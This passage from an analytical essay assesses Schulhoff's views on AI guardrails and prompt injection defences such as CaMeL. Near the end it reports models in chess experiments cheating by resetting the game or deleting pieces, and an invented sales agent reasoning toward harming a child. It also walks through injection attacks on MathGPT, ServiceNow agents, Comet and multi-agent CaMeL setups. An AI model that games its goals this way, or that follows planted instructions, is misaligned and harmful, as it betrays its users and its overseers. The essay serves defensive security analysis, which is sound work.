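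Schulhoff would leave guardrails out altogether, but others in the security business accept a limited role for them. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a Black Hat conference talk, Brauchler (2025) compared guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to a website for known kinds of attack. He imagined a history in which developers had relied on those firewalls as their first and often only defence, and vulnerabilities had persisted. Palo Alto Networks warns that relying on guardrails alone "creates a false sense of security", though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a broader AI security package, Prisma AIRS.

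Schulhoff's concession about Anthropic is stronger evidence against his slogan that guardrails do not work. He said that the company's constitutional classifiers had made it "much more difficult" to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its Claude models. The classifiers filter the model's inputs and outputs, so they are guardrails by his own definition. He added that people can still get the information in under an hour, and that automated systems can too, but he gave no data for either claim. Classifiers that take a skilled attacker most of an hour to get past may well stop an unskilled one.

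He explained why this success might not carry over to agents. A developer can train a model never to discuss how to build a nuclear weapon. But an email assistant has to send messages when its owner wants them sent and refuse when an attacker has planted the request, and the two requests may look identical. So the classifiers contradict his general claim about guardrails, but they don't show that a filter can protect an agent from indirect prompt injection.

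Shrivu Shankar, who builds AI agents for cyber defence, also expects guardrail companies to fail, but for the opposite reason. He argues that the makers of the main models are racing to fix the flaw themselves, and that a new model every six to twelve months can suddenly make an outside product obsolete. He thinks that as models improve, outside filters will catch fewer real attacks and raise more false alarms. His work depends on capable models, so he has a personal interest in this prediction.

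Schulhoff has heard similar views from many people and doubts them. Models do better on fixed tests, he said, but a person can still break them in under an hour. The October study gives Shankar some support. Without any filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75% against GPT-5 Mini, which completed nearly as many ordinary tasks. Changing the model therefore helped more than adding three of the four filters to Gemini. But GPT-5 Mini was still far from secure, and Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise the success rate against it.

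### A thin public reaction

Rachitsky predicted that the December interview would "cause quite a stir", but it seems to have drawn little public response from named people. Alex Komoroske, formerly of Google and Stripe, is the only named outsider whose support Rachitsky quoted, and he gave his view before the recording. He said that none of the problems had "any meaningful mitigation" and that only slow adoption had prevented a massive attack.

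Two unnamed readers left comments on Schulhoff's essay. One agreed that guardrails and red teaming were worthless but proposed "Field Coherence" as the real defence, without explaining it. The other made a better point about the vast number of possible prompts. A con artist also has endless things to say, the reader wrote, but the target catches on after perhaps three failed attempts. The reader asked whether an AI system could do something similar.

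A filter that is weak against endless attempts could still be useful for detecting attackers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who gets 300 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone locked out after three failures has about a 3% chance. But the system has to recognise the failures as attacks and link them to one person, who might open new accounts or send each malicious email from a different address. If the filter is free to download, as many guardrails are, an attacker can also practise on a private copy. Schulhoff recommended logging inputs and outputs, but said that ordinary companies could do nothing with the logs for security. That seems too pessimistic if they can use the logs to block repeat offenders.

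### The forecasts for 2026

Schulhoff predicted a "market correction" for AI security companies within a year of the December episode, perhaps within six months. He expected businesses to realise that guardrails don't work, and revenue to "completely" dry up for companies selling guardrails and automated red teaming. He thought these companies already earned little and that larger security companies had overpaid for them.

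The six-month version of the prediction failed. In July 2026, Alspach (2026) reported "surging demand" for products that secure AI applications and agents in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*. Investors were still funding such companies in September, when HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they run, raised $100 million, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. On the same day, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* on a new company whose product checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions.

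Funding shows only what investors expect. Acquisitions are no better as a test, since Schulhoff already saw them as a sign of misplaced enthusiasm. They did continue, and *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's deals. In August, the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

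Revenue is a better test, and it went up. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 1 September, the company said that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, within four quarters of going on general sale. A quarter later the figure was nearly $170 million. Zacks, an investment research firm, reports that the product's customers had risen from 100 to more than 300 in one quarter earlier in the year. The company has an incentive to present its sales well, and the package also covers identity security, model scanning and monitoring, so the share of revenue that comes from guardrails is unknown. But the package also includes automated red teaming, the other product whose revenue Schulhoff expected to vanish.

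His forecast looks more accurate for companies that sell only a filter. In an October interview, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole said that standalone prompt injection detection was "on borrowed time". Care expects it to be absorbed into larger products and the model makers' own guardrails. That would be bad for small vendors, but their customers would still be buying filters as part of something bigger. By early December 2026, with about two weeks of Schulhoff's year left, the collapse he described had not come. Strong sales show that he misjudged how soon customers would come round to his view, but not that guardrails work, since he thinks customers buy them out of ignorance.

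He also predicted no "significant progress" in adversarial robustness within the year. He saw some promise in new model designs and in exposing models to attacks much earlier in training, but did not think laboratories had put enough resources into early exposure.

This forecast is harder to score, because he never said how much progress would be significant. Sales figures can't settle it. A better score against a fixed list of attacks in a system card, the safety report that a laboratory publishes with a new model, can't settle it either, because his main complaint about vendors' tests was that they used such lists. The closest he came to a standard was his estimate that a person needs less than an hour to break the best-defended models. The forecast remains open, but it would be wrong if skilled attackers who were free to adapt now routinely needed days, or if they failed against agents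 that handle untrusted email.

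## What can go wrong with AI agents, and what he advises

If filters cannot reliably stop attackers, a company has to limit what a successful attack can achieve. In the December episode, Schulhoff advised assuming that a user can make an AI system leak any data it can read and take any action it can take. The user can also choose the order of the actions, so two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an assistant that can look up customer records and send email could be made to email the records to a stranger.

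With this rule, a company can work out its risk without estimating how hard its model is to trick. The company lists everything the system can read and do, then crosses off whatever the user could read or do without it. For a chatbot that answers common questions and sees only the current user's data, almost nothing is left, so Schulhoff would add no defence. A user who tricks it into explaining how to build a bomb could have tricked ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini instead. This exemption doesn't apply if the chatbot can search the internet, or if one user can leave text that another user's session will read.

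In his essay, Schulhoff also exempts chatbots that retrieve documents, if the permissions are set correctly, and agents that run code in isolation with no access to outside data. He says such attacks are no concern in 99% of cases, but gives no source for the figure.

Schulhoff accepts that a tricked chatbot can embarrass its owner, but he says anyone can edit a web page in their browser and take a screenshot, so a fake conversation looks the same as a real one. That argument holds for private chats but not for a bot that posts in public. The Remoteli.io bot could do little more than reply to tweets, yet by his account the replies looked terrible for the company, which shut it down. Posting under a company's name is an action, so the rule would have applied to that bot.

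Legal harm fits the exemption less well. A shop's chatbot might promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, even to a customer who asked in good faith. Schulhoff's essay classes such errors as safety or capability problems rather than security problems. That division is reasonable, but the shop may still face a dispute over the refund. To prevent a specific unwanted behaviour, such as recommending a competitor, he suggested in June training the model on attempts to provoke that behaviour.

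### MathGPT, and securing a system instead of a model

MathGPT was a website that answered maths questions with GPT-3. The model was bad at exact calculation, so the site had it turn each question into Python code, ran the code on the same server as the application and showed the result. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone got GPT-3 to write code that exposed the server's settings, including the secret key that gave the site access to GPT-3. The same person also carried out an attack that could have brought the site down. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* classifies the case as an exercise and names Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp as the person behind it. Schulhoff said that whoever took the key reported the problem responsibly.

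Schulhoff advises running the code the model writes in a container, a sealed-off environment on a different system, and returning only a cleaned-up result. A visitor can still trick the model into writing hostile code, but the container holds nothing worth stealing. He said prompt injection is "completely solved" in that case.

In June he had told Lenny's Podcast that prompt injection is "not a solvable problem". He was talking about models, which nobody can train to resist every trick. That is compatible with his December statement about one application, whose builder can decide what a tricked model can reach. He also said in June that most breaches reported as prompt injection came from poor ordinary security, and MathGPT fits that description.

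"Completely" is still an overstatement, because a container protects a key only if the key is kept outside it, and an endless calculation can tie up the machine unless the developer limits its time and memory. Visitors could also keep using the site for free access to GPT-3. Learn Prompting's *Code injection* reports that MathGPT is now secure, but asks readers not to attack it because its owners pay for every call to the model. AVID's record of the repair lists a new key and a filter on certain prompts, but not a container. Schulhoff tells companies not to rely on that kind of filter.

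### ServiceNow, Comet and the espionage campaign

Rachitsky gave his own example, from a report published on the day they recorded. ServiceNow sells software for running company help desks, and its AI agents can pass work to one another. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, set up a user account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. From that account, he wrote a ticket containing instructions to copy in the text of a restricted ticket, using other agents if necessary. When an administrator had a harmless agent categorise his ticket, the agent passed work to a more powerful one, and the restricted text appeared where the test account could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant administrator rights and to email records out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

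Schulhoff said this might be the first case he had heard of with actual damage. But Costello was running a test, and AppOmni reports no victim. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

The case shows that Schulhoff's rule should cover more than an agent's users, because it is safer to assume that anyone whose text an agent reads can direct it. Costello's attacker never spoke to an agent. The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so someone with few rights could use all of the administrator's by filing a ticket. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into small teams, having a person approve any step that changes records or sends email, and using AppOmni's own monitoring product.

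Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can act on web pages. Schulhoff said that malicious text on a page had tricked it into leaking a user's account data. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, credit the research to Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, a rival browser maker developing a similar assistant. They explain that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025).

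This too was a demonstration, and Schulhoff's essay acknowledges that such attacks had not yet occurred "in the wild". ToolsLib, a software site, reports that Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix two days later was incomplete, and Brave found that a later one had not fully worked either. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that in October Brave hid instructions from the user as nearly invisible text in a screenshot. Schulhoff concludes that Perplexity cannot patch the problem without removing many of the browser's features.

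In his most serious example, a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 real organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. MITRE dates the campaign to September 2025 and says the group was probably linked to China. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and stopped it.

Schulhoff correctly explained that the attackers split their work into requests that each looked legitimate. But he also said they were able to "hijack" Claude Code, and he compared it to a virus that thinks for itself. The attackers were Claude Code's users and gave it its orders, so by his own definitions this is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. His permissions rule could not have helped the victims much, because the agent belonged to someone else. Anthropic was better placed to notice the attack, which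 fits his remark that only the leading laboratories can use their logs for security.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile email

Some agents have to read strangers' text and act on it. In Schulhoff's example, the owner of an inbox wants an AI assistant to forward anything operational, such as a bill, to the head of operations, but a hostile email tells the assistant to send the material to an attacker as well. For agents like this, he recommended CaMeL, a design from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

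Schulhoff said that CaMeL grants an agent only the permissions that the user's request requires. If the user wants a summary of their email, the agent can read email but not send it, so a planted instruction to send something fails. If the task requires both reading and sending, he said, CaMeL "can't really help", because the agent then has every permission the attack requires.

The real design does more than that. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models. Applied to the inbox, it would work roughly like this:

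1. A privileged model reads the owner's request but never sees the emails. It writes a short program that fetches them, checks whether each is operational, and forwards those that are to the head of operations.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves reading an email, it gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return an answer, in this case yes or no.
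3. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, it checks the labels against policies that people have written. If the action breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the owner.

The hostile email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything or add a step to the program. The owner supplied the only destination in the program, so the attack fails even though the task involves both reading and sending.

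On 10 February 2026 Schulhoff added a note to his essay, which had described CaMeL in the same way. He called the passage "a mischaracterization of the original implementation" and wrote that "this type of attack does not work against it". He left the old text below the note and said he hoped to amend it. The mistake was important because CaMeL is most useful in the combined case. Ordinary permissions can already restrict an assistant that only needs to read.

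CaMeL still leaves the data exposed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that an injection can change the value of a variable but cannot instruct the privileged model. An attacker could use an injection to get a hostile email classed as operational, so that it reaches the head of operations, who might believe it.

The danger is greater when the program has to take an address from an email. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the last message and send him a reminder. An attacker could make the quarantined model return a different address, so the program would send the reminder to the wrong person. The labels are meant to catch this by recording that the address came from an email. The interpreter then sends the message without asking the user only if the address is already trusted.

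### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with and without planted attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a later run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The competing defence completed 59. The testers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up, which may partly explain CaMeL's low score.

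Schulhoff distrusts results such as zero successes on a fixed list of attacks. This result means more for CaMeL than it would for a filter, because CaMeL does not depend on recognising an attack. But the protection is strict only where the labels are accurate and someone has written good policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found gaps in the labelling. For example, if a program changes a note only when an account balance is above a certain sum, an unchanged note reveals that the balance is not above that sum, but CaMeL doesn't label the note as secret.

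Protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On the team's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. None succeeded once the team made agents pass instructions and data to each other separately.

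CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, and they warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have to maintain a policy for each. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version that operates a computer. Tokens are the units of text that providers charge for. When Rachitsky asked whether companies could just buy CaMeL, Schulhoff said it was a concept and that adopting it often meant rebuilding the system.

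In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) highlights other designs, from 11 researchers, that require a similar sacrifice. All of them deliberately stop an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

### Staff, records and human approval

Schulhoff also wants companies to train their staff and to employ someone who understands both AI and ordinary security. In his experience, a traditional security specialist may look at a site like MathGPT and never ask what happens if someone tricks the model. He leans towards hiring an AI researcher, but the remedies he trusts most, containers and tight permissions, come from traditional security. A company that already has good security engineers may do better to teach them how models fail, as his essay also suggests.

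He recommends keeping logs mainly to learn how people use a product and to improve it. He also praised a tool from the security company Repello that finds the AI systems a company is running. A security chief might know of three chatbots, he said, when the company has 16, plus five other AI systems. The company can't restrict the permissions of systems it has lost track of. If an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection and no such defence fits, his last suggestion is not to deploy it.

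Schulhoff is less hopeful about having people approve risky actions. He thinks it is very good for security and useful for now, but expects customers to demand agents that finish a job without interrupting anyone. Willison worries instead that people who see too many requests will start approving everything. Both objections apply to CaMeL, which may need a user's approval for unfamiliar addresses, and to AppOmni's advice on ServiceNow.

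Tallam and Miller propose asking the owner for approval less often. An agent could read open data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change its owner's files, and need stronger approval to send email or move money. But an assistant that sends email all day could still interrupt its owner constantly.

### Harm that no attacker asked for

In June, Rachitsky asked about misalignment, in which a model does something harmful that nobody told it to do. Schulhoff said he had once dismissed such stories as "a load of BS" because he thought researchers had forced the failures. He changed his mind partly because of chess experiments by Palisade, an AI research group. As he recalled them, models that were told to win and had access to the game's software sometimes cheated by resetting the game or deleting the opponent's pieces. He said Anthropic had seen something similar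 without any malicious prompting. The chess experiments show that a model can break unstated rules to reach a goal, but they don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary work.

Schulhoff explained his concern with an invented story about an AI sales agent. A user asks the agent to contact a chief executive. It emails her, gets no reply, and hires someone online to find her phone number. Then it learns that her baby daughter takes up her time, and reasons that she would be easier to reach without the child. Schulhoff said that people see at once where to stop, but that the line is very hard to spell out for a machine. The story is extreme, though its early steps are easy to imagine.

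Permissions help here too, because they limit what an agent can do whatever its reasons. For example, an assistant without permission to spend money can't hire an investigator. In December, Schulhoff described a field called control, in which researchers assume that the AI itself is malicious and study how to get useful work out of it safely. CaMeL helps less because it relies on the privileged model to write a sensible program, and only the policies can block a harmful one.

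Despite these risks, Schulhoff said he was "very against" halting AI development. He distinguished people who want to stop AI from those who want to regulate it, and thought nearly everyone supported some regulation. His main argument was that AI could improve medicine by discovering treatments, helping with surgery and saving doctors time on paperwork. He had also read posts by people who said ChatGPT had diagnosed them better than specialists. These are reasons to want AI, but they have no bearing on how likely the failures he had just described are.

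### The forecast of real-world harm

Schulhoff predicted in December that tricked agents would start causing real-world harm within a year. He admitted that his field had worried too early in the past. Researchers had shown that tape on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car's vision, but he knew of nobody who had done it on a real road. He expects agents to be different because they are now powerful enough to do damage.

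He did not say how much harm would count, and the cause matters as much as the amount. If any attack carried out with an agent counts, the espionage campaign had met the forecast three months before he made it, but its operators were giving the orders themselves. Ordinary security failures don't support his argument either. Security Boulevard's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* describes another ServiceNow flaw, in which a failure to check who was making a request (broken authentication) exposed the company's agents to hijacking. If an agent did damage while pursuing its owner's goal, that would instead support his June worry about misalignment.

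The December forecast comes true only if someone loses data, money or something else of value because an agent followed planted text. The MathGPT, ServiceNow and Comet cases do not count, because researchers found and reported those weaknesses. The evidence that attackers are trying is stronger. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues cited research that had found planted instructions on public web pages and in other real sources. Those findings show intent, but not that an agent followed the instructions and caused a loss. The forecast remains unproven, but the lack of a known victim does not refute it, because a company that loses data this way may never find out which email or web page its agent followed.
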